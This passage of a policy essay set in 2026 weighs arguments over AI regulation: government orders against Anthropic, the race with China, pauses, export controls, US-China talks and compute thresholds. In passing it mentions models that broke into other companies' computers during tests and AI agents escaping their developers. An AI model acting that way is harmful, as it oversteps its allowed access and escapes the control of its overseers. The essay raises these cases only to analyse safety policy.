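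Six months later, the D.C. Circuit provided better evidence for Patel than any of these hypotheticals. Two judges read "manipulate", which sounds more definite than "catastrophic risk", to cover a company's openly declared limits. But this also weakens his conclusion, because if officials can use a procurement statute this way, Congress doesn't protect AI companies much by declining to pass an AI statute. Patel himself lists other ways to coerce a company, including permits for the power plants that data centres need, antitrust cases, and quiet pressure on the contractors who supply its chips and money.

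All these powers exist without the new law, so $q$ in the earlier notation should count only the chance of tyranny that a safety statute adds. Patel gives a reason to think it would add some, since the statute would directly target what a government most wants to control, but he doesn't estimate how much.

He also admits that he has no good alternative. He thinks some regulation is inevitable and could help companies that want to be more careful but fear losing to rivals. He would ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuse of AI. He doesn't think companies can prevent surveillance by refusing to take part, because any government will soon have access to open models that can read a camera feed. He says he changed his mind repeatedly while writing and might do so again.

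### Andreessen's charge of inconsistency

Andreessen posted on X that everyone who had wanted government control of AI was now against it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and has spent years calling for more oversight of frontier AI, took the charge personally. In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, Wiblin (2026) replied that one can support public oversight of how companies train powerful models and oppose forcing a company to assist with domestic surveillance. Andreessen had treated many separate questions as a single choice between less government and more.

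Wiblin compared this to a fire chief with the legal power to close streets. Someone who supports that power isn't a hypocrite for objecting when the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes to let people through.

Wiblin also argued that the government's conduct didn't fit the reasons people gave for it. The writer Ben Thompson had suggested no state would tolerate a private company with something as powerful as nuclear weapons. Wiblin said a government worried about that would regulate the whole industry, rather than single out one company and then accept from OpenAI the same terms for ending a contract that it had found intolerable from Anthropic. Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, thought elected leaders, not executives, should decide how the military uses its tools. Wiblin answered that democracy lets voters choose their leaders but doesn't oblige anyone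 to sell those leaders whatever they ask for.

This refutes Andreessen's charge but is a weaker reply to Patel, who doesn't accuse anyone of approving the Pentagon's behaviour. He argues that a power outlasts the people who asked for it. If voters expect a future fire chief to take bribes, they have a reason to act before he takes office and limit the power to close streets. Cities give fire chiefs that power anyway, because fires are dangerous and courts can deal with a corrupt chief. Whether the same reasoning applies to AI depends on how dangerous AI is, which Patel and Wiblin may not disagree about much, and on how well courts restrain officials. The evidence from 2026 suggests that courts do so unevenly. Lin blocked one designation within about three weeks, but the other was still in force more than eight months after Hegseth signed it.

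### Why Shapira was pleased

On 16 June, while Fable was still unavailable, Shapira welcomed the ban in a livestream, *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*. He conceded nearly every criticism of it, calling it a "clown show" done for bad motives, with explanations that changed from day to day and no thought for China or a treaty. But people had told him for years that no government would ever stop an AI model, and now one had. That precedent mattered far more to him than the reasons. He would like to stop AI development about where it is. Failing that, he wants governments to be ready to stop it, since nobody knows which new model will be too dangerous.

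Prakash Narayanan, one of the hosts, agreed that the technology industry had been deluded to think it was untouchable, but he was more worried about how the government had acted. To him, this kind of unstructured regulation looked selective and almost vengeful, "a little bit of a small tyranny", and he thought it would make people in the industry mistrust the government.

The precedent is narrower than Shapira suggests. The order withdrew two finished models from customers, but it didn't stop Anthropic from training the next one, and it didn't apply to OpenAI, Google or anyone in China. Anthropic also obeyed within hours, so the case is little evidence of what would happen if a company or country resisted. The June order does show that the US government can take a popular AI product off the market overnight without asking Congress, and both Shapira and Patel can use this in their arguments.

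A pause that looks like a political grudge could also make the next one harder to get, even if the evidence for it is good, because people will remember that nobody showed them the evidence for the first.

### Would a safety statute have helped?

Neither order relied on an AI safety law, including the disclosure laws that some states had passed. Skeptics of regulation can argue that the orders show officials will use broadly worded laws against anyone who annoys them. Safety advocates can argue that clear standards are needed, since the abuse happened where Congress had set none for judging a model.

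Anthropic takes the second view. In its statement of 12 June, it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Shortly before the order, Amodei had described such a process in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It would apply to models above a compute threshold and was modelled partly on aircraft regulation.

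| | Supply-chain designation | June directive | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A supplier might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product | National security | Unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated AI research that speeds up the other three |
| Evidence required | The Secretary's determination | None given in the letter | Testing by a qualified third party |
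| What officials can stop | Defence purchases and use in defence work | Access by foreign nationals | Deployment to anyone |
| Protection for the company | Notice and a chance to respond, which Anthropic says it didn't get | None offered beforehand, by Anthropic's account | Safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions |

Amodei's proposed law would have made the June order harder to issue in the form it took. Cyberattacks are one of the four risks it covers, so officials could have raised the same worry, but an outside tester would first have had to examine the bypass. Refusing to assist with surveillance isn't one of those risks, so it would not have been grounds for blocking Claude under the law. Hegseth could still have made the designation under the procurement statutes.

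Amodei's proposal would not repeal those statutes or narrow the export controls. If Congress passed all of it, officials would keep every power they used in 2026 and gain a new one that lets them keep a model from American users directly. To reduce the danger of arbitrary rule, the new law would also have to be the government's only way to block a model on safety grounds, and it would have to forbid agencies to punish a company for the limits it sets on its own product.

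Procedures also protect a company only if courts enforce them. The trade associations that backed Anthropic argued in their *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) that the Department had failed to follow the steps § 4713 requires. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority treated the failures as harmless on the grounds that hearing from the company first would not have changed Hegseth's mind. A judge who applied the same reasoning to an AI safety statute could excuse an official for skipping the third-party test if the official was already sure enough of the result.

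## Losing ground to China or to less careful developers

A safety law binds only the companies that a government can reach. Skeptics argue that such a law slows the developers who obey it while rivals, in China or elsewhere, continue at full speed and eventually overtake them. The first very powerful AI system would then belong to a government with worse aims, or a company less careful, than whoever would otherwise have built it.

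Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese dominance, because he thinks the Chinese Communist Party wants to use AI to control its population and will spread that system abroad. US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would be won by building, not by hand-wringing about safety. Three months later, a *New York Times* interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause AI in an emergency, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Donald Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in September 2026 and said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

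The same argument applies to companies within one country, but a law can partly solve the problem there, which makes it easier to address than foreign competition. A developer that slows down voluntarily risks losing ground to every competitor. A national law slows all the developers in the country, except those that break it or fall below its threshold.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, meaning that the follower needs six months to reach the leader's present level. Both advance at the same speed until a rule takes away a share $s$ of the leader's speed. Each month the follower now makes a full month's progress and the leader only $1-s$ of one, so the lead shrinks by $s$ a month and the follower catches up after

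$$\frac{6}{s} \text{ months}.$$

| Share of speed the leader loses | Time until the follower catches up |
|---|---|
| 5% | 120 months |
| 50% | 12 months |
| 100% (a full stop) | 6 months |

Catching up matters only if it happens before somebody builds the very powerful system. A leader with a six-month lead that loses 5% of its speed still gets there first if the system was less than 114 months away at full speed, but if it loses half its speed, the system must have been less than six months away. With a temporary stop, the leader loses only the months for which it stops, so a three-month pause would halve a six-month lead.

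The formula assumes that both speeds stay constant. If AI systems start to do much of the research themselves, the leader will speed up first, and a small delay just before that point could reduce its lead by more than the table shows. Export controls might slow the follower, or smuggled chips might speed it up.

The formula also assumes that the follower doesn't copy the leader. At the opposite extreme, a follower only reproduces what the leader did six months earlier. If the leader halves its speed, this follower soon slows down too and stays six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after six months and then has nothing left to copy. Real followers do some copying and some work of their own. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American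 technology. If the accusation is true, part of China's speed depends on America's, and the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than the table implies.

### What disclosure laws cost the leader

Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimated how much the main American proposals for AI regulation would cost developers. Most of the proposals would have the largest developers publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report the results. Alexander put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do such tests, at \$5 million and \$15 million. He assumed that testing would cost a large company \$25 million, about a thousandth of his lower estimate for training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about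 1% of training costs, and he guessed that the next round of rules might add another 1%. With that combined 2% cost, a developer that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times bigger.

Alexander treats a tenfold advantage in compute as equivalent to a lead of one to two years. If every doubling adds the same amount of time, losing 2% of compute sets the leader back by three to six days. This setback happens once, whereas in the formula above the leader loses ground every month. His figures come from rough estimates and conversations, so they could be well off. If the true delay were ten times longer, the leader would lose one to two months, a noticeable part of a six-month lead but not all of it.

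So the race argument is very weak against a disclosure law and very strong against a long pause by one country. Its strength against a licensing regime is somewhere in between, and depends mostly on how long the agency takes to decide.

### How much worse the rival would have to be

A rule can shorten the lead and still make the world safer, if it makes the leader's own system much safer. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 20% if the leader builds the first very powerful system and 30% if the rival does, and that the rival has a 10% chance of being first. The overall risk is

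$$0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 21\%.$$

Now a rule reduces the leader's risk to 15% but raises the rival's chance of being first to $r$. The overall risk becomes $15\% + 15\% \times r$, which is below 21% if $r$ is below 40%. If the rule reduces the leader's risk only to 19%, $r$ has to be below about 18% to keep the overall risk under 21%.

Someone who expects a Chinese victory to end in permanent tyranny will put the rival's figure much higher. If it is 60%, the more effective rule is worth having only if $r$ is below 20%. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control of an unregulated superintelligence above 90%. If the danger is about that high whoever builds it, being first helps very little, and any rule that improves the odds is worth losing a few months' lead. Skeptics and safety advocates can therefore agree on every fact about Chinese chips and still disagree about the race.

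### The American lead in 2026

Early in 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Six months is therefore a reasonable figure for the worked example, and it falls within the four to seven months by which the best open models, mostly Chinese, trail closed ones. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

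The United States has a much larger lead in chips. In 2025 Alexander put total American compute at ten times China's. He also cited a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chip makers were "probably many years behind". Bessent is defending his government's policy, but few independent analysts would dispute that China is behind in chips.

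A large lead in chips has produced a fairly small lead in models. If a tenfold advantage in compute were worth one to two years, Chinese models should be further behind than Epoch found. The one-to-two-year estimate may be too high, or Chinese developers may make up some of the difference by copying.

The race may be about who adopts AI fastest as well as who builds the best model. Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow": accepting models one or two years behind while putting AI into factories, robots and drones faster than America does. He thinks American rules are most likely to hurt by slowing adoption. His example is Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which as passed required institutions that use AI for important decisions to assess algorithmic discrimination every year and to let people appeal. A school or a small business might respond by not using AI at all. Safety laws aimed at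 frontier developers don't apply to such users, so concern about China is a stronger argument against Colorado's law than against those safety laws.

### China's rules for its own developers

China has regulated public AI services more heavily than the United States, though the race argument often assumes that Chinese developers face no rules. Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion, which in practice includes chatbots. Output must uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should keep at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. By the end of 2024, the internet regulator had registered 302 services.

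Further rules for AI services that imitate human beings took effect in July 2026. The *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable their customized human-like agents, so the rules do make Chinese companies give up products. The draft export controls of October 2026 could also stop them from publishing their best models abroad.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all stayed within months of the American frontier while subject to the 2023 measures. This suggests that pre-release approval of consumer products doesn't have to cripple a country's developers. Chinese regulation mainly protects the state, though, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square is no less likely to escape human control. The 2023 measures also exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a Chinese developer can train a very powerful model and use it internally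 without registering it. The assumption that rivals would continue at full speed is therefore wrong about many products but mostly right about training.

### Belrose's case against a pause

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the research group EleutherAI, gave the most detailed account of how a pause could backfire. She did so in her essay for the 2023 debate on pausing AI, where she also gave the warning about permanent tyranny under a world authority. She thought governments were unlikely to agree on a worldwide pause, so most of the essay is about a pause in only some countries.

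She expected such a pause to push AI development abroad, starting with the researchers who cared least about safety. They would join foreign laboratories, or run illegal ones at home and train their models remotely on foreign computers. Governments outside the agreement would court investment. The countries that paused would have to resume before the others caught up, regardless of how much their safety researchers had achieved by then. They might also be tempted to attack a country that was getting ahead.

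The end of the pause would bring another danger. Most proposals for a pause stopped training but not the development of better chips. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling every two and a half years, so after a ten-year pause it would buy

$$2^{10/2.5} = 16$$

times as much, and after twenty years 256 times as much. Developers could use all of that at once when governments lifted the ban. Abilities might then jump so quickly that nobody had time to find and correct faults in one system before the next arrived. Belrose thinks most of the danger from misaligned AI lies in sudden jumps of this kind. Lifting the pause gradually would help, she wrote, but politics might not allow it, and the permitted compute would still rise faster than it would have without a pause.

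She also predicted that safety research would stall, because researchers would have nothing stronger than GPT-4 to study. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on, and she thought their theories from that period were of little use and often misleading.

PauseAI responds to the displacement argument by saying that it mainly wants an international pause, under a treaty that China would also sign. Belrose objects that this risks tyranny, so in her view a pause would be either easy to evade or oppressive. A pause could fall somewhere between the two. The US Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres targets something close to the remote training she described. Governments can evidently obstruct this kind of evasion without a world authority, though the rule is too new to show how well it works.

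The argument about a sudden jump depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. After six months, a dollar would buy only about 15% more computing power. Companies could also stockpile chips, so the actual jump would be larger, but still far less than sixteenfold. Belrose's argument is much stronger against a ten-year pause, unless the pause also limits chip production, as MIRI's draft treaty could.

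Her point about safety research has weakened since 2023. A pause now would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4, including some that have broken into other companies' computers during tests. They would have plenty to study for a year or two. After that, researchers might again be studying systems unlike their eventual successors.

### Protecting the lead with export controls

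Safety advocates who accept that there is a race usually reply that if a lead gives a country time to be careful, slowing its follower gives it more. After DeepSeek's models drew wide attention in January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". Anthropic has since argued, in a paper that imagines two outcomes for 2028, that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should above all avoid helping China catch up.

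Alexander expected safety rules to reduce a tenfold American advantage to about 9.8-fold, whereas selling China the best-value advanced chips could have reduced it to about twofold. Yet some of the people who warned most loudly that safety laws would make America lose the race, including Sacks, also wanted to relax chip controls. This suggests that some people who make the race argument care more about avoiding regulation than about winning, though it doesn't refute the argument itself.

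Alexander also thinks that safety rules may lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and security that stops a rogue AI from copying a model out of a data centre also makes the model harder for spies to steal. Chips that report their location would expose smugglers now and help inspectors enforce any future treaty.

The controls have been inconsistent. The United States has licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced chip but not the company's best, though Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few while they try to develop their own. The November rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. In the same week, Trump suggested that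 Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go on sale to China in two or three years.

Opponents of the controls say the restrictions push China to make its own chips. Alexander answers that China would do this anyway, since it has wanted to be self-sufficient for decades. Bessent's remark about the missing orders fits both views. The controls have also strained relations with China, whose commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule.

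### How racing raises the risk

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has some level of ability and chooses how careful to be, but being careful slows it down. The fastest team wins, and whether its system causes a disaster depends on how careful the team was. If two hostile teams know each other's strength and the weaker one takes no care, the stronger one can be only as careful as its lead allows, which is hardly at all if it is barely ahead. More teams, or more hostility between them, make a disaster more likely.

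The model partly supports the skeptics, because whoever has a comfortable lead can be careful and still win. But it also shows that going faster may not help. If the US speeds up and China does the same, the gap between them doesn't change and both have less time for safety. Alexander believes that most Chinese leaders can tolerate being a year or two behind because they don't take superintelligence seriously. They may start to if American officials keep announcing that the winner will dominate the world.

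Unlike the teams in the model, real governments can agree on how careful everyone must be. Two governments would both gain from such an agreement if each feared an uncontrolled system more than it valued being first, but each would need a way to know that the other was complying.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei has argued on both sides of this question. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe, Semafor reported. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk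 posted "Dario is right". A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

The first step should slow development only a little, unless the evaluators can delay a release. The second would shrink the American lead if only American companies took part, and competitors may also need the government's permission under antitrust law to agree to slow down. How much they could slow down would depend on the size of the lead. With a six-month lead, the companies could halve their speed for six months and still be three months ahead, but a year at half speed would erase the lead. Any longer slowdown would need China to join, which is Amodei's third step.

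### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China used the meeting partly to object to American restrictions on its AI sector, according to *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian report from 24 Chasa. Later that year Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue.

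The first session took place in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold another round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The governments then set that round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網.

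Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) At the summit, Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

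None of this slows AI development. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, but neither has offered to limit training. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

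The talks may still be useful. Former American officials argue that they show Washington China's advances and weaknesses, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). McGuire thinks the talks could build some confidence, but that the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as relations currently allow. Military contacts are growing too. Officials from the two armed forces met twice in November to discuss crises and unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

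Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel can't work until both governments have domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. The U.S. government can't warn China about an escaped AI agent if the company that built it hasn't reported the escape. Disclosure laws like California's already require such reports, but to state officials. A federal version would supply part of what the channel needs.

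## Reply one: rules that reach only the largest developers

A federal law on incident reports would have to specify which companies must report. Safety advocates usually tell skeptics that the list can be very short. If a rule applies only above a very high level of training compute, startups, academics and most open projects never reach that level, so the rule can't bankrupt them or stop them from publishing their models.

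Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, argues that small firms would be worse off without a threshold. Critics often want regulators to judge each model by its actual dangers, but that requires testing, and a startup can't afford extensive tests of every new model as easily as Google can. With a threshold that slowly rises, only a handful of the largest developers would have to run the tests, and officials would restrict a model only if the results were bad.

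Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank where Ball now works, took a similar view in 2024 in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Samuel Hammond on why AI Progress is Accelerating*. He saw the threshold as a practical way to direct oversight to the three or four companies that could train a model with $10^{26}$ FLOP. He wouldn't write the number into a statute, because the technology changes too fast.

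A high threshold does not protect the companies above it. The 2026 orders applied to Anthropic, which any of these thresholds would probably cover. The reply therefore addresses fears about startups and open models better than it addresses fears about state power.

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token comes from how training works. For each token, the model performs about two operations with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the size of the largest Llama model that Meta released in 2024, therefore takes about

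$$6 \times (400 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

This is well above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ but only about a third of the $10^{26}$ threshold in American rules. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count toward the estimate of training compute.

An outsider can check the figure from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip performs $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week at top speed. At 40% of that speed, 20,000 of these chips would take about 24 weeks to train the model in the example. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm the rough total without seeing the model.

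Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run costs about \$7 million at $10^{25}$ FLOP and about \$70 million at $10^{26}$. They assume a low rental price and leave out the cost of staff and experiments. Few startups can spend \$70 million on one training run, so a high threshold spares them.

It is less clear which computing to count. The EU includes the compute used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because later training usually added about 1%. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reported industry estimates that later training made up 10 to 20% of the total, and many observers expected the share to grow. They also ask whether to count failed runs, or the compute used by a model that keeps learning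 after release. If two states answer differently, the same model could fall under the law in one but not the other.

### Where the laws draw the line

| Rule | Whom it covers | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025 | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ FLOP, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The Commerce Secretary |
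| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Developers of general-purpose models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, and of others that the European Commission designates | The Commission |
| SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ FLOP that cost over \$100 million to train | A state agency, from 2027, for the compute figure |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ FLOP, with fuller duties if yearly revenue exceeds \$500 million | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

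The executive order made developers tell the government about large training runs, describe their security and share test results, but it didn't let officials block a model. Its compute threshold was lower for biological models because specialized ones need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have two levels. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Its developer then has documentation and copyright duties, with the partial exemption for open models. A developer whose model passes $10^{25}$ FLOP has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer can try to show that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate smaller models that do, so the threshold is only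 a starting point.

Legislators added SB 1047's cost test because cheaper chips would otherwise have brought more and more ordinary models under the law. At Heim and Koessler's prices, \$100 million buys about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so the cost test would already have exempted some models above the compute threshold. They cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, \$100 million would buy four times as much after a little over four years, about $5.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and the law's effective threshold would have risen without a new vote.

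SB 53 uses the company's revenue instead. A developer with less than \$500 million in annual revenue has lighter duties, whatever models it trains. This protects startups, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state and international rules agree on what developers must do but differ on what the rules should govern. A threshold can also matter outside the law that contains it, since courts and regulators might use training compute as a proxy for risk when they apply existing law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out.

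### How many models are above the lines

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above $10^{26}$ FLOP, and only a handful above $10^{25}$. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that by April 2025 there were two publicly available models above $10^{26}$ and about 30 above $10^{25}$. Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above $10^{25}$. The first model above $10^{26}$ in its data is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025.

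Both groups also forecast how the numbers would grow. Epoch AI's forecasts in this table come from *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | $10^{25}$ FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | $10^{26}$ FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 models | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | $10^{26}$ FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 models | 10 to 80 |
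| Epoch AI | $10^{26}$ FLOP | Start of 2030 | 235 models | 61 to 528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch's come from a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario for AI investment. Both groups extrapolate from a database of notable models, so their counts miss some obscure ones. They also count models rather than developers, and one developer may release several models above a threshold. Some models never go on sale in the EU or the United States. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies were at the frontier in 2025.

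The counts rise because the compute used for the largest models grows four- or fivefold a year. If a threshold is set at the compute of the largest training run, after two years of fourfold growth it will be only a sixteenth of the compute of the new largest run. So the claim that a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP reaches only three or four companies was true when Hammond made it, but it gets weaker every year that the threshold stays the same.

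The lowest thresholds that safety advocates propose would also reach smaller developers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them specify compute limits, and the level at which they ban training ranges from $10^{24}$ FLOP in MIRI's draft to $10^{27}$ in two others. MIRI's draft starts to require approval at $10^{22}$. By May 2025, Epoch already knew of at least 324 models that were probably above $10^{23}$, ten times that level. Someone who supports MIRI's limits therefore can't promise that the rules would reach only the largest developers.

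### Better training methods

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold in

$$\frac{\log 10}{\log g} \text{ years}.$$

Take an ability that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today:

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | Time until it needs $10^{25}$ | Time until it needs $10^{24}$ |
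|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 25 months | 50 months |
| Sixteenfold | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 10 months | 20 months |

The threefold rate is close to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues for language models over the previous decade. The sixteenfold rate is much faster, but not absurd if AI systems start to do a large part of AI research.

Chips also get cheaper. After 25 months at the threefold rate, the training run needs a tenth of the compute, and each operation costs about half as much. A \$70 million run would then cost about \$3.5 million, which many startups could afford.

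Regulators face a dilemma, which Heim and Koessler also describe. If the threshold stays at $10^{26}$ FLOP, a model as dangerous as those the rule was meant to cover can fall below it, because better methods need less compute. If regulators lower the threshold to keep up, the rule starts to cover startups and universities, and safety advocates can no longer say that it affects only the largest developers. The first problem has already begun to matter, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro probably falls just below even the EU's threshold.

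Heim and Koessler don't think the line has to fall as fast as methods improve. Society may adapt to an ability before it becomes cheap. Tests may show that models above the line are fairly harmless, which would be a reason to raise it. Cheaper chips could be another, since they bring smaller developers above the line without making any model more dangerous. But a regulator who raises the line for that reason accepts more risk in exchange for a lighter burden.

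If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, defenders have about two years between the first model trained with $10^{26}$ operations and an equivalent trained with $10^{25}$, but if it falls sixteenfold a year, they have ten months. Open models trail closed ones by even less on AISI's cyber tests, four to seven months, partly because their developers use more compute each year as well as better methods.

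Transformer's article doesn't address this long-run question. It defends thresholds as a way to notice a dangerous ability when it first appears, which will probably happen at one of the largest developers. That defence holds up fairly well, but a threshold is much less useful for controlling the same ability two years later.

### Other ways to stay below the line

Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first o1 models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and do better on many tasks when given more time. The small version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition of a covered model.

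*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing training-compute threshold attaches any duty to compute spent in use. Legislators could add that compute to the total, but then a popular homework helper would cross the threshold and a secret hacking tool might not. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about $8 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP for each token it produces, at two operations per parameter. An answer that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses $8 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, and ten billion such answers use $8 \times 10^{25}$, more than twice what the training took. A limit on the compute spent on any one task would make more sense, but to enforce it a regulator would have to know what customers were doing.

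Another method is distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces the training data for a smaller "student". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note, explains that the student may be nearly as capable as the teacher and still take less than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens, which takes $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and a student with 30 billion parameters trains on them, which takes another $1.8 \times 10^{23}$. Even counting the teacher's output, the total is about a tenth of the EU's threshold. The Commission could still designate the student because of its capabilities, but it would first have to learn what they are.

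Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run can raise a model's abilities as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. A model trained with $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP could then perform like one trained with $4 \times 10^{25}$ or more. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a buffer. They also expect the largest models to benefit from the same improvements, so the models trained with the most compute would usually remain the most capable.

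Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes over the duties for it only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. This protects the thousands of small businesses that adapt models for their own use, but it also means someone could use little compute to add a dangerous skill to an existing model and have no duties under these rules.

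All these laws also depend on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check the figures. Transformer's article questions whether a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That is probably right about outright lies, but while the rules on failed runs and artificial data remain unclear, a developer just above the threshold can choose a favourable way of counting without lying.

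### Is compute good enough as a filter?

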